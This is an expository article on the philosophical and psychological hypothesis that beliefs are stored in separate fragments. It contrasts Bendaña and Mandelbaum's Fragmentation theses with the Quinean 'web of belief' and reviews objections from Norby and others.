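# Belief fragments as cognitive data structures

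## Two accounts of how beliefs are stored

Fragmentation is the hypothesis in philosophy and cognitive science that the human mind stores beliefs in many separate data structures, called fragments, and can access one without accessing the rest. Philosophers have discussed divided or compartmentalized belief since the early 1980s, often to allow for the limits of human reasoning. *The Fragmentation of Belief* (Bendaña and Mandelbaum, 2021) develops the idea into a list of psychological claims and contrasts it with an older view, on which all of a person's beliefs are connected in a single web.

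*Belief*, Mandelbaum and Ballarini's (2025) entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, defines belief broadly, as the attitude people have when they regard something as true. Its examples range from the existence of God to Jakarta's being bigger than a breadbox. Believing something in this sense requires neither strong conviction nor conscious thought. Suppose Ana believes that the pharmacy next to her office closes at six. She still believes this when she isn't thinking about it. Philosophers call the belief "occurrent" while she is thinking about it and "standing" the rest of the time. Nearly all of a person's beliefs are standing beliefs at any given moment, so a theory of belief should explain how they are stored and what brings them back to mind.

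### What makes a state a belief

Many philosophers and cognitive scientists start from functionalism, the view that a mental state's causal role makes it the kind of state it is. That role consists of what causes the state, what behaviour it leads to and how it interacts with other mental states. Ana's belief that the pharmacy closes at six came from reading the list. Because she wants to collect her mother's tablets, the belief leads her to leave the office by half past five. She can also use it as a premise, inferring that if her meeting runs until a quarter past six, she will have to send somebody else.

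Functionalists disagree about where to look for this role. Common-sense functionalists take it from platitudes, the things about belief that everybody knows and knows that everybody else knows. Psychofunctionalists leave it to empirical psychology. Porot and Mandelbaum, in *The Science of Belief*, compare the task with discovering the nature of gold. People picked out gold by its surface properties before they had chemistry, which could then establish whether the samples shared an underlying nature and what it was. Similarly, everyday talk of belief picks out a rough class of states, and experiments have to settle what those states have in common. The answer may be surprising, or there may be none. If psychologists discover no laws about hoping, for instance, then hope is not a kind that cognitive science can use, whatever its place in ordinary conversation.

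Porot and Mandelbaum expect belief to fare better. People's predictions from one another's beliefs and desires mostly come true, which is some reason to think that beliefs are real causes. Beliefs also appear as causes in experiments that have little to do with philosophy. One of their cases, which no platitude about belief covers, is a 2015 study of smokers by Gu and colleagues. Smokers who wrongly believed that their cigarettes contained nicotine showed the same activity in a brain region involved in learning from reward, and the same learning curve, as smokers who got nicotine and knew it. The response was weaker in smokers who got nicotine but believed that they hadn't.

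Whether psychology can discover the role of belief matters for the question of storage, because we know very little from common sense about how a mind stores its beliefs. If psychology can discover that role, it may turn out to include facts about storage, such as which circumstances cause a belief to be retrieved and which changes leave it unaffected.

Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have a mental representation of it, stored in memory and ready for use in reasoning and action. On this view, Ana has a representation in her mind that means that the pharmacy closes at six, and her belief consists in that representation playing the right role in her reasoning and action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), most contemporary philosophers of mind probably accept the bulk of this picture. Dispositionalists hold instead that to believe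 that the pharmacy closes at six is to be disposed to act and think as though it does, whatever goes on inside the mind. Ana would answer "six" when asked, hurry at ten to six, and be surprised to find the door open at seven. The encyclopedia illustrates this view with Rudolfo, an alien who arrives by spacecraft, settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. Nobody knows what is in his head, and he may have no representations there at all, but it still seems natural to say that he believes that a field goal is worth three points.

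Two objections to dispositionalism are standard. The first is that a belief doesn't determine any behaviour on its own. Ana hurries at ten to six only if she wants the tablets and believes that the pharmacy stocks them, so a behavioural account of her belief has to mention other beliefs and desires, which it was supposed to explain. The second is that some beliefs hardly show in behaviour, as with a Muscovite in 1937 who thinks Stalin's purges wrong and keeps quiet. A dispositionalist can reply that even respectable laws in physics hold only other things being equal, and that it is unfair to ask for more precision here. That reply has some force, but it doesn't answer a different objection, that Ana's tendency to say "six" is itself what a psychologist would want to explain, and that a stored item retrieved by the question would explain it.

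Bendaña and Mandelbaum side with the representationalists, and they have to, because their theory divides a store of beliefs into fragments. A dispositionalist can describe the way Ana's dispositions vary from place to place as fragmentation, but on that view there is no store to divide. Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that philosophers' usual talk of fragments does not refer to anything psychological. Bendaña and Mandelbaum, however, intend their fragments as real parts of a cognitive architecture, the fixed organisation of a mind's stores and processes.

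### The belief box is not a theory of storage

Representationalists say that a person who believes something has a representation of it in her "belief box". The phrase refers to the role the representation plays. It doesn't mean that all her beliefs are stored in one undivided container, which would be implausible. Ana could believe, hope or doubt that the pharmacy closes at six, or imagine it for a story, and on the representational view the same representation could figure each time. To say that it is in her belief box is to say that she has it as a belief rather than, for example, as a hope.

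Most attacks on functionalist theories of storage have nevertheless targeted the "belief box" metaphor. Bendaña and Mandelbaum list three objections. Eric Schwitzgebel objected that a box forces a yes or no on cases where people only partly believe something, Daniel Dennett that it turns useful abstractions into concrete objects, and Paul Churchland that sorting mental states by their functional roles is unscientific. Bendaña and Mandelbaum find these worries overblown, since the metaphor was a convenient label for functional roles and did not describe the layout of memory.

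Ana's state is a belief because of its role. How it is stored in relation to her other beliefs is a separate question, which includes whether it can come to mind without them and whether they change when it does. Someone who holds that beliefs are stored representations could think that they form one consistent whole or that they are stored in many separate pieces. Bendaña and Mandelbaum set aside the first question and argue about storage, where they think a single view has gone largely unchallenged.

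### Five theses against five

That picture is the web of belief. In 1951 the philosopher W. V. Quine compared a person's beliefs to a vast connected field that adjusts under the pressure of experience, and he and J. S. Ullian later called it a web. Scholars dispute whether Quine meant this as a description of human psychology. Bendaña and Mandelbaum are not very concerned with whether any philosopher ever held the whole view. They think it is implicit in much current work, and they point to general models of human cognition such as EPIC and SOAR, and to many models based on probability theory. These models are built on the assumption that whatever a person has encoded in memory is available to guide what she does.

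The web account is attractive because people can bring almost anything they know to bear on almost anything else. Suppose Ana finds out that a colleague who has been telling her things for months is a practical joker. What he said about the pharmacy, the bus timetable and the new manager all becomes doubtful, though these subjects are unrelated. If all her beliefs belong to one connected structure, it is easy to see how a single discovery could affect her beliefs about all these subjects.

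Bendaña and Mandelbaum turn the metaphor into five theses, which they call the Web. They oppose it with five theses of their own, which make up Fragmentation. In the table, P stands for any claim, such as "the pharmacy closes at six."

| The Web | Fragmentation |
|---|---|
| **Unity:** beliefs sit in a single database. | **Isolation:** the information that cognitive processes can use sits in distinct data structures, each accessible independently of the others. |
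| **Quineanism:** belief revision is sensitive to global properties of the person's total set of beliefs. | **Locality:** updating, belief revision included, normally takes place within one fragment at a time. |
| **Consistency:** when any belief changes, all the others adjust to remain consistent with the change. | **Inconsistency:** a fragment that holds both P and not-P will set off a revision; P in one fragment and not-P in another need not. |
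| **Uniqueness:** storage contains no duplicates of a belief. | **Redundancy:** different copies of the same belief may sit in different fragments. |
| **Conservatism:** the more revisions a change of belief would require, the less likely it is to happen. | **Multiple Resistance:** the beliefs that most resist revision are those with the most copies. |

In this version of the example, the colleague is honest. One morning at the office he tells Ana that the pharmacy now closes at eight instead of six, and she believes him. If the Web is right, she loses the old belief and whatever depended on it, such as her belief that she can never collect the tablets after a late meeting. If Fragmentation is right, the mind finds fragments by their labels, which in the first instance stand for places, and the news may go into a fragment that belongs to the office. The fragment that belongs to her kitchen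 was inactive at the time and still holds the old closing time. That evening, at the kitchen table, she asks her brother to go to the pharmacy for her because she thinks it closes at six.

The contrast between Unity and Isolation depends on what counts as one database. Bendaña and Mandelbaum count databases by what the mind can access together. They see no important difference between a mind that has two databases but can open only one at a time and a mind that has one database but can reach only half of it. They also admit that they have no idea how to tell a poor search from a poorly organised database. Isolation is therefore a claim about which beliefs can guide Ana at one time, and it leaves open where in her brain they are.

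The two accounts also differ on locality. In the Web, Ana weighs the colleague's news against everything she believes, whereas in a fragmented mind she weighs it only against the fragments that are open. She can therefore miss conclusions for which she has every premise. Porot and Mandelbaum make this point with the inference from P and "if P then Q" to Q. Ana might learn at the office that the pharmacy is open at seven, and work out at home that if it is open at seven, she can stop there after choir practice. Even if the inference is fully automatic, she may never conclude that she can stop there, because the two premises have not been open at the same time.

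Inconsistency allows contradictions to persist only between fragments. Within a fragment, the mind detects contradictions automatically and tries to resolve them. Bendaña and Mandelbaum use "contradiction" mainly in a formal sense, where one stored item is the explicit negation of another, as with "the pharmacy closes at six" and "the pharmacy does not close at six". It is less clear how either theory handles a conflict that takes a long chain of reasoning to expose.

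Redundancy relies on the distinction between types and tokens. If the word "six" is printed twice on a page, there are two tokens of one word type. Redundancy is a stronger claim than the view, long accepted by philosophers, that a person can have two different concepts of one thing without realising it. According to Redundancy, Ana can have the same belief, that the pharmacy is next to the post office, in both her kitchen fragment and her office fragment, and each copy can change or operate without the other. The Web is simpler because it has only one item for each belief.

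The last pair contradict each other less directly than the rest. Removing a belief with forty copies would take forty revisions, which sounds like Conservatism. But under Conservatism, a belief's resistance to revision depends on how many other beliefs would have to change with it, so the truths of logic and arithmetic, on which indefinitely many others depend, are the hardest to revise. Under Multiple Resistance, it depends on the number of copies, and a belief on which little else depends could have many.

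Fragmentation is a stronger claim than the denial of the Web. The Web is a conjunction of theses, so it is false if any one of them is false. A mind with one database containing a few duplicates would be enough to refute it. Fragmentation is also a conjunction, and it adds positive claims about where revision happens, where consistency survives and what makes a belief hard to change, so both theories could easily be false. Some of Fragmentation's theses also only allow for possibilities. Copies "may" exist, and conflicts across fragments "need not" lead to revision. A mind with no copies and no conflicts would be compatible with both of these theses, which is one reason the argument has to depend on what the theories lead one to expect.

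### Three opposed predictions

The two accounts differ first in what they predict about stored contradictions. The Web predicts that when people acquire new information, they resolve all conflicts between it and their existing beliefs, other things being equal. Fragmentation predicts that people will very probably store inconsistent information. Ana's evening at the kitchen table is only weak evidence for Fragmentation, because the Web describes what the system is built to do, and its defender can attribute a single leftover contradiction to tiredness or haste. Bendaña and Mandelbaum allow both sides this distinction between competence and performance. A pattern of people keeping both beliefs and using each in its own predictable circumstances would count against the Web. Bendaña and Mandelbaum's own prediction needs more than the thesis of Inconsistency, which is only that contradictions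 can survive. It also requires that people take in conflicting claims fairly often, which Bendaña and Mandelbaum support with a separate, controversial theory that people at first believe whatever they read or hear.

The theories differ more on context. If Ana's whole set of beliefs guides her reasoning, then a change of surroundings that has no bearing on the task should typically make no difference to what she recalls or concludes. Asked when the pharmacy closes, she should give the same answer in the kitchen as at the office. Fragmentation predicts such extreme sensitivity to context that an experimenter could get independent responses to the same question merely by changing something irrelevant about the situation. The change has to be irrelevant because nobody doubts that surroundings can remind people of things. The evidence must therefore show more than that Ana thinks of the pharmacy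 more quickly when she can see it from the window.

The remaining prediction concerns which beliefs people give up last. According to the Web, these are beliefs about logical and mathematical truths, because revising one would force a potentially infinite number of other changes. According to Fragmentation, they are the beliefs people identify with, above all beliefs about themselves, even if those beliefs are contingent or false. Suppose Ana believes she is reliable but forgets the tablets three weeks in a row, which is evidence that she isn't. Her belief that she is reliable supports far fewer of her other beliefs than her belief that six is less than eight does. The Web therefore implies that her belief about her reliability should be much easier to dislodge, while Fragmentation implies the reverse.

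That implication also needs a further premise, because Multiple Resistance implies only that the most copied beliefs are the most stubborn, not which beliefs those are. Bendaña and Mandelbaum supply it with the notion of a core belief, a belief about oneself, such as that one is good or competent, that is active in almost every context. Ana brings her opinion of herself to both the kitchen and the office, so a mind that stores information by context would have many opportunities to store that opinion.

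### How much Bendaña and Mandelbaum claim

Bendaña and Mandelbaum try not to let their argument depend on whether Ana still really believes in the old closing time after accepting the new one. Some readers will say that she doesn't, and that what remains in the kitchen is something less than a belief, such as a habit or a trace. Bendaña and Mandelbaum use a minimal notion of belief, on which a belief can be true or false, can be caused by perception, and can enter into inferences. Anyone who wants to reserve the word for states that a person endorses on reflection can read "information" instead. The question of structure remains, they say, for anyone who thinks that the human mind processes stored information at all.

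This makes the theory hard to dismiss on verbal grounds, but it also makes one of its conclusions less surprising. It would be remarkable if a person believed two contradictory things in the full sense that she would stand by both. But it is closer to what we would expect of any large store of information that her memory contains two conflicting pieces of information, each of which can be used in an inference. Fragmentation requires only this weaker claim, and a finding can support it without showing that she believes both things in the full sense.

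Bendaña and Mandelbaum think that the available evidence fits Fragmentation better than it fits the Web, but they state that they have not shown the Web to be false or Fragmentation to be true, and they "suspect that the truth lies somewhere between both extremes." Porot and Mandelbaum write more bluntly that human belief storage is not a web. Many intermediate positions are possible. Bendaña and Mandelbaum leave open whether people have a central, undivided store of concepts on which all the fragments could draw. Porot and Mandelbaum describe each fragment as internally consistent and free of duplicates, which makes it rather like a small web, so part of the dispute is about how much of a person's belief store has these properties.

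A later formulation, in Bendaña's (2024) doctoral dissertation *Fragmentation and Some Applications*, drops more of the original claims. It defines minimal Fragmentation as the view that human access to information is best modelled as selective, with some variable determining what becomes available, rather than always on and global. Ana would fit this description even if she had no duplicate beliefs and copies had nothing to do with stubbornness. Bendaña argues that even this minimal view is not neutral about the nature of belief, since it weakens the explanations that a naive dispositionalism can offer and undercuts some classic arguments that representationalism credits people with too few beliefs.

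## What makes a fragment a real structure

Isolation, the first of Fragmentation's five theses, is the claim that the mind contains separate structures. Its implications depend on what Bendaña and Mandelbaum mean by a "data structure". In computing, a data structure is an arrangement of information that makes some operations easy and others hard. For example, a printed phone book lists people by surname, so a reader who has a name can find the number in seconds. If she has only a number, she may have to go through the whole book to find the name, although the book contains both.

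Suppose Ana's office fragment contains the pharmacy's new closing time, the code for the printer and the name of the manager's dog. If the fragment is a data structure in the intended sense, Bendaña and Mandelbaum expect that recalling one of these items will activate the rest. The office fragment can also be active while her kitchen fragment is inactive, and nothing in the kitchen fragment then affects what she concludes or does.

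None of this depends on how the brain stores the information. The cells that encode the office fragment could be mixed in with those that encode the kitchen fragment, just as parts of two computer files can be scattered across the same disk. Subject matter doesn't determine which beliefs share a fragment either. The printer code and the dog's name are together because Ana learned them in the same place.

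Bendaña and Mandelbaum mention similar theories from memory research in the mid-1980s. In one of these, the theory of "headed records", memory consists of isolated structures that a search can reach only through their headings, not their contents. Bendaña and Mandelbaum say the philosopher Christopher Cherniak also meant his compartments as parts of a cognitive architecture, though they think he said little about how the compartments work.

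### Fragments as descriptions of behaviour

Other philosophers talk about fragments without claiming anything about storage. Robert Stalnaker represents a person's beliefs as a set of possible worlds, or complete ways things might be. Ana believes that the pharmacy closes at six if it closes at six in every world in her set. The set and her desires together are supposed to explain what she does. If one set explains her behaviour in the kitchen and a different set explains her behaviour at the office, Stalnaker attributes two belief states to her. Each is a disposition she shows in a different kind of situation.

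Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo make this idea more exact. In one example, a woman knows the word "dreamt" and can spell it, but she can't think of an English word ending in MT when she needs one for a crossword. They describe her with an "access table", in which each row pairs a task with a probability function. The function for the question "Is 'dreamt' a word of English ending in MT?" gives a high probability to the worlds where it is, while the function for the crossword clue gives those worlds a low probability. The table records which information guides her in which task, and it would be equally correct whatever was going on in her head.

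Egan's *Fragmented Models of Belief* uses an example to show why someone would want a fragmented model. A friend of his was watching a film when a storm cut the power to the house, so the friend went upstairs to check email on the computer instead. The friend knew that the computer needed electricity. If we use a single set of beliefs to explain everything the friend did, we have to leave out either this knowledge or the belief that the computer would work. Egan's model uses one belief state to explain the trip upstairs and another to explain the embarrassment that followed.

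Bendaña and Mandelbaum think that theorists of this kind are content to treat fragments as a modelling convenience. Egan's chapter and Bendaña and Mandelbaum's both appeared in *The Fragmented Mind*. Aronowitz (2023), reviewing the collection for the *Philosophical Review*, gives good reasons to doubt that the two groups are describing the same thing at different levels of detail. She points out that some questions make sense for only one of the groups.

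One of these questions is when a new fragment forms. Bendaña and Mandelbaum answer that new environments open new fragments. Aronowitz imagines seeing a chart of pastries in a Portuguese class and storing what she learns from it apart from her other knowledge of pastries. On Bendaña and Mandelbaum's view, opening a fragment is a mental event with ordinary causes, and it can happen even if nothing on the chart contradicts her earlier beliefs. For a dispositionalist, she has a second fragment only if part of her behaviour is at odds with the rest, so a second fragment that agrees with the first is impossible by definition. There may also be no moment at which a fragment begins.

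Accounts of fragments also differ on whether a single fragment can contain a contradiction. If a fragment is a set of possible worlds, it can't contain one and still guide action. There is no possible world in which the pharmacy both does and does not close at six, so a fragment that included both claims would be the empty set. Bendaña and Mandelbaum, however, claim that when a fragment contains both P and not-P, the mind starts a process of revision. This requires that a fragment can contain a contradiction, at least briefly. Their claim would be false if people turned out to leave such contradictions alone.

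Aronowitz also discusses a question from Egan. If a modeller may add a belief state whenever behaviour is hard to explain, what stops the belief states from multiplying until they merely redescribe the behaviour? Aronowitz thinks this question makes sense only for a dispositionalist, because on a representationalist view a person simply has however many fragments she has. That is right about what the representationalist means, but in practice a psychologist who posits a new fragment each time somebody's answers change has the same problem as Egan's modeller. She also needs evidence for each fragment that is independent of the answers it is supposed to explain.

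### Fragments and mental files

Bendaña and Mandelbaum compare fragments with mental files because they think people search both by their headings. The idea of a file is older in psychology and has a fairly definite use there. *Mental Files in Psychology, Philosophy, and Linguistics* describes the "object file", a visual representation of one particular thing that lets a person store, update and retrieve information about its features. The visual system has to determine when an object in view is the same one as before and so belongs in the same file.

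Philosophers use files to explain how someone can think of one individual in two ways without realising it. Aronowitz's example is a person who knows of Havel the politician and Havel the playwright but hasn't discovered that they are the same man. Similarly, suppose Ana buys the tablets from a Mrs Lindqvist and sings in a choir with a woman called Ingrid, without knowing that they are the same woman. Ana may believe that Mrs Lindqvist can't sing and that Ingrid sings beautifully. She can think both thoughts in the same minute without noticing a conflict, because she has two files on one woman. In the case of the closing time, however, she thinks of the pharmacy in the same way in the kitchen and at the office, and she misses the conflict because she never has both beliefs in mind at once.

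Murez (2021), in *Belief Fragments and Mental Files*, argues that fragments and files have distinct and complementary explanatory roles, and defends a model of belief that includes both. Ana's case shows how the two could fit together, since a file collects information about one individual, while her office fragment has information about a pharmacy, a printer and a dog. But Bendaña and Mandelbaum allow any concept that matters enough to a person to head a fragment. If Ana had a fragment headed by her concept of the pharmacy, it would contain much of what a file on the pharmacy would, and their explanatory roles would be harder to tell apart.

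### Norby's argument against fragments

Norby argued in 2014, against philosophers such as Lewis, Stalnaker and Egan, that fragments explain nothing. Bendaña and Mandelbaum don't cite him, but his argument is important for them because it consists of separate objections to fragments as modelling devices and as parts of the mind.

Norby adapts his main example from David Lewis's description of his own muddled beliefs about Princeton. A man called Magellan believes that Apple Street runs north-south, that Banana Street runs east-west, and that the two are parallel. Some of the directions he gives would be correct if the first two beliefs were true, and others would be correct if the third were. He has never brought all three to mind at once. A fragmentationist says the third belief is in a different fragment from the other two, and different contexts activate the two fragments.

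Norby asks what this adds, and his answer goes roughly as follows:

1. Since Magellan sometimes acts on one fragment and sometimes on the other, the theory predicts what he will do only if it tells us when each fragment is active.
2. The fragmentationist therefore needs a law connecting the two: if you believe that p, then whenever the fragment containing this belief is active, you will be disposed to reason and behave as if p is true. Norby calls this the fragmented belief law.
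3. But for a fragment to be active is nothing more than for its beliefs to guide behaviour.
4. And if a belief is guiding your behaviour, you are disposed to reason and behave as if it is true.
5. So the law tells us only that when you are disposed to behave as if p is true, you are disposed to behave as if p is true.

The fragmentationist could make the law informative by using psychologists' findings to state the actual conditions in which each belief becomes active. Norby replies that we could then make all the predictions from the conditions alone. If we know that Magellan uses his third belief whenever somebody asks him for a short cut, we can predict what he will say, and we gain nothing by adding that the belief is in a fragment.

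The fragmentationist could instead make a weaker claim, that a person who believes p will behave as if p in some circumstances. Norby objects that this is also true of states that aren't beliefs. Suppose a friend tells you that the man with the gold tooth stole her hat. You know the tooth isn't gold, but you go along with it to keep the conversation moving. For a few minutes you behave as if the tooth were gold, though you never believe it.

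Norby also objects that what psychologists know about memory already explains cases like Magellan's. People retrieve a memory more easily when they have retrieved it recently or often, and when their surroundings contain a suitable cue. Someone who can't name the capital of Oregon may remember it when she sees the letters "Sal". Different memories have different cues, even within the same memory system. Norby imagines a person who believes that octopuses have eight legs, that octopuses aren't arachnids, and that every creature with eight legs is an arachnid. A picture of an octopus may remind her of what she believes about octopuses but not of her ideas about spiders, so she doesn't notice the contradiction.

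Many psychologists think the mind has one system for knowledge about living things and another for knowledge about tools and other objects. Octopuses and spiders would both belong to the first. A fragmentationist would have to draw a boundary inside this system, where psychologists have drawn none. Norby also rejects the idea that fragments are clusters in a network of associated memories. Links in such networks can be temporary, dependent on context, or stronger in one direction than in the other. Two beliefs may be closely associated in one respect but not in another, so the network has no fixed borders that could separate fragments.

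The octopus case suggests a rival to both Fragmentation and the Web. On the single-store account, all of a person's beliefs share one store, and the cues present determine which of them she retrieves. This account differs from the Web because most of Ana's stored beliefs have no influence on her at any given moment, and it doesn't posit fragments. In the kitchen, she retrieves the belief that the pharmacy closes at six because the kitchen happens to be a good cue for that belief and a poor one for her newer belief that it closes at eight.

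### What fragments would have to explain

Bendaña and Mandelbaum can reject Norby's third premise because their account of activation doesn't mention behaviour. Their basic rule is that a fragment becomes active when something in the surroundings matches its heading, and they propose further rules for cases where nothing does. If this account is right, that Ana acts on what is in the active fragment is a discovery, not a tautology.

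Norby anticipates such a reply in a footnote. He accepts that research on activation in cognitive science is not trivial. But psychologists often find that a person doesn't use a piece of knowledge even though it is active, in which case the fragmented belief law would be false. This is a problem for the law as Norby states it. Bendaña and Mandelbaum need only a weaker law, on which beliefs are available for use when their fragment is active and unavailable when it is inactive. An experiment could refute the second half of this weaker law by showing that people regularly use information from fragments that should have been inactive.

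The hat example is also less of a problem for Bendaña and Mandelbaum than for Stalnaker. A theory of what makes belief special would have to rule out your going along with the gold tooth as a belief. But they use such a minimal notion of belief that going along with it may well count, and their argument doesn't need a stronger notion.

The claim that fragments are unnecessary once we know what activates beliefs is harder to answer. Suppose psychologists had a complete list of the cues that bring back each of Ana's beliefs. Fragments would add something to this list only if her beliefs came back and changed in groups, and these groups were more regular than we would expect from each belief's cues taken separately.

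We can make this more precise with an imaginary experiment. Many people each learn two unrelated facts in the same room, for instance a printer code and the name of a dog. Later, in a different building, an experimenter tests each person once on both facts. Call the facts A and B. If each fact has its own cues and they operate independently, then with the cues held fixed,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B).

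Suppose instead that both facts are in one fragment, which the test opens for half the people. Those people recall each fact with a probability of 0.8, and the rest recall neither. Each fact then has a 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 probability of being recalled. If recalling one fact were independent of recalling the other, 16 per cent of people would recall both. On the fragment theory, 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 32 per cent, would recall both.

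Some people have better memories than others, which would also lead to the two facts being recalled together more often than independence predicts. So the experimenter should compare pairs of facts learned in one room with pairs learned in different rooms. A good memory should help with both kinds of pair, whereas a fragment for each room should help especially with pairs learned in the same room.

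A result like this would answer part of Norby's objection. A psychologist could then predict something about a new fact from the place where a person learned it, without first finding out which cues retrieve it. Fragments would therefore be more than a way to redescribe the list of cues.

But it wouldn't refute the single-store account. Its defender can say that the room became a cue for both facts. On this explanation, half the people happened to think of the room during the test, and that thought brought back each fact separately. The percentages would be exactly the same, because thinking of the room replaces opening the fragment as the common cause of both recalls. Similarly, if recalling the printer code seems to bring the dog's name with it, the code may remind people of the room, and the room of the dog. And if people revise only the beliefs they have retrieved, beliefs that come back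 together will also tend to change together, whether or not they are in a separate structure.

Experimenters also have to be careful with cues that contain part of the answer. Egan describes Lucille, who can't say what the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* was called, but who answers "Yes, of course" when asked whether it was Gretl. Egan says that the two questions require exactly the same information. Aronowitz disagrees, and she seems to be right. Someone who remembered only the first letter of the name could often answer the yes-or-no question, because the question supplies the rest. The letters "Sal" help people think of Salem in the same way. We would expect such cues to help anyone, so the improvement is no evidence that a person's beliefs are divided. Aronowitz also objects that Elga and Rayo's tables treat an informative question as the same sort of condition as, say,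 being made to spin in a circle. The best evidence for fragments would come from changes like spinning, which give the person no information about the answer.

*Belief Fragments and Mental Files* raises a dilemma for both fragments and files, which threaten to be either "explanatorily lightweight or empirically refuted." Norby's two objections fit this dilemma well. If any pattern in what a person recalls is enough to say she has fragments, the theory explains very little. If a fragment must be a group of beliefs that a person regularly recalls together, the theory explains more, but it would be false of someone who recalls a different combination of beliefs for every cue.

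### One store or many

Bendaña and Mandelbaum concede a good deal to the single-store account in a footnote, where they count databases by what the mind can access together, so a mind with one store and a selective search can satisfy Isolation. Suppose all of Ana's beliefs are in one large store, but her search always returns either the group she learned at the office or the group she learned in the kitchen. Bendaña and Mandelbaum would have no reason to deny that she has fragments, while a single-store theorist could say that she has none. They would agree about everything she will recall and disagree only about whether to attribute the grouping to the store or to the search. Bendaña's later minimal definition goes further in this direction, since it requires only selective access, not separate stores.

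The concession also limits what can be concluded from the evidence. Bendaña and Mandelbaum argue that the Web can't explain why a change of context changes what people recall, because on the Web all of a person's beliefs are always available. The criticism is fair, but the single-store account drops that assumption. An experiment in which people answer differently in different rooms is therefore evidence against the Web, but it doesn't settle whether they have many stores or one.

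Isolation still has some content on the generous way of counting, because it conflicts with some versions of the single-store account. In Norby's version, each belief has its own set of cues, and these sets overlap in many ways. A picture of an octopus brings back one collection of beliefs, a picture of a squid brings back a slightly different one, and a seafood menu brings back a third that shares a few members with each. There would then be no stable groups of beliefs, so no belief would belong to a particular fragment. Isolation requires at least that the groups stay much the same from one occasion to the next. Psychologists could find out whether they do without first settling how many stores there are.

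Bendaña and Mandelbaum admit in the footnote that they don't know how to tell a bad search from bad organisation, yet much of their theory in the rest of the chapter consists of separate claims about the two. For example, they say that people organise new information under the heading of the place where they are, and that people search the headings before the contents and stop when they find a match. Suppose Ana can't recall the printer code at home. The code may be under the wrong heading, or her search may have stopped too early. If no evidence could tell these apart, then at least some of the detail in the theory is arbitrary, and a different division between store and search would do just as well.

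The difference between store and search might still show up elsewhere. Redundancy allows independent copies of one belief, which would be much harder to imitate with a single store that has one entry per belief, however selective the search is. An investigator who could disable the search and leave the store intact could also check whether the information was still there. Researchers who study human memory, by contrast, have to rely mostly on what people say and do.

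### Limited access without fragments

*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* (*Manuscrito*, 2025) defends a view that explains people's limited access to what they know by how they process representations, without appealing to fragments. It defines access by behaviour. A system has access to some information, in a given condition and for the purpose of a given behaviour, if in that condition it is disposed to produce the behaviour when the information is present and not when it is absent.

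The article borrows from Stalnaker a simple machine that receives two whole numbers. Component A registers whether the first number is odd or even, and component B does the same for the second. Together these results determine whether the sum is odd or even, but the machine can't act on that information because nothing in it combines them. If we add a component C, which gives one output when exactly one of the numbers is odd and another output otherwise, the machine can act on whether the sum is even.

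One part of the machine registers whether the first number is even, but the machine as a whole has no access to this information. C alone controls what the machine does, and it gives the same output for two odd numbers as for two even ones, so the machine can't act on whether the first number is even. According to the article, this is limited access without fragmentation. If the information were in a fragment, it would guide the machine's behaviour in some context, and it never does.

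The article's main complaint concerns logic. Suppose that formula s₁ obviously entails s₂, and that s₂ obviously entails s₃, but that the step from s₁ to s₃ is hard to see. Elga and Rayo represent a person in any one condition by a coherent probability function. If she recognises both of the obvious entailments in that condition, the function must satisfy

P(s₁) ≤ P(s₂) ≤ P(s₃).

It then also respects the entailment from s₁ to s₃. The theory therefore implies that she has access to this entailment in that condition, although she may be unable to say whether it holds. Jens Christian Bjerring and Weng Hong Tang made this objection in 2023. Dividing her beliefs into more fragments doesn't help, because the problem arises inside a single fragment.

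A machine that works on one formula at a time avoids the problem. The article describes one that tries to turn the first formula into the second by applying a rule of inference, and stops when its time is up. Suppose it has time for four steps, and each of the two obvious entailments takes three. The machine will confirm both, but it will run out of time on the six steps from s₁ to s₃. This explanation doesn't require us to divide the machine's beliefs.

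The article is aimed at Stalnaker and at Elga and Rayo, and its logical objection doesn't apply to Bendaña and Mandelbaum. Their fragments contain particular representations, but not automatically everything that follows from them. The consistency they expect within a fragment is mainly the absence of explicit contradictions. Ana could have s₁, s₂ and all the relevant rules in one fragment and never infer s₃.

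It is also doubtful whether Fragmentation, as a theory of cognitive architecture, is an alternative to processing. The article defines a processing explanation as one that refers to how a system manipulates its representations, and this can include the system's internal organisation. It counts Cherniak's theory of compartmentalized memory as an attempt at such an explanation, but warns that his compartments are very close to fragments and may face the same objections. Bendaña and Mandelbaum's rules for storing and searching seem to qualify as well. The article does propose to explain every case of limited access by processing, without appealing to fragments. But it doesn't offer such an explanation for any actual human mind, which it says would need empirical evidence, and it remains neutral on whether fragments help to explain other things, such as implicit bias.

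Its examples mostly concern conclusions that a system hasn't reached. A shortage of time or attention explains well why a person believes some axioms but not a theorem that follows from them. Ana's mistake in the kitchen is different, because she heard at the office that the pharmacy closes at eight and needs no inference to get from there to the right answer. A processing account has to explain why she retrieves the old belief in the kitchen and the new one at the office. It can do this only if it includes some rule about which representations a person works on in which surroundings. Bendaña and Mandelbaum try to state such a rule in their proposals about headings.

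## How fragments are opened and searched

Bendaña and Mandelbaum propose five principles about headings and a rule about when a search stops. They call these proposals speculative, and aim only for a hypothesis that intuition and existing data don't obviously rule out. If the proposals are right, we can work out which beliefs will guide Ana once we know where she learned them, where she is now, and what somebody has just asked her.

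### Five principles and a stopping rule

The Environmental Principle is that new environments open new fragments. Suppose Ana goes into a cafe called Bar Bert for the first time and learns the word "pusillanimous" there. She comes to believe that cowards are pusillanimous, and that the word is a needlessly pretentious synonym. Both beliefs go into a new fragment with the heading BAR BERT, her concept of the cafe, although neither is about the cafe.

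Since places contain other places, one trip can open several fragments. A first visit to Spain opens separate fragments for Spain, Madrid's airport and the Sagrada Familia. Bendaña and Mandelbaum expect the SPAIN fragment to contain less than the fragments for particular cities, because the traveller won't be thinking of Spain everywhere she goes in the country. They don't say how small a new environment can be, though they suggest elsewhere that each new room counts as one, other things being equal.

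According to the Headings Principle, a search prompted by something in the surroundings goes first through the headings of fragments, not their contents. If somebody mentions Bar Bert, Ana will therefore be quicker to recall that cowards are pusillanimous. Bendaña and Mandelbaum add that if somebody asks her for a pretentious synonym, coming up with "pusillanimous" will activate everything else in the BAR BERT fragment. But it is hard to see how she would come up with the word, since the question doesn't mention the cafe and a search through headings can't find a word that is only inside a fragment. Unless she happens to be at Bar Bert, she would have to find it by one of the fallback principles, more or less by luck.

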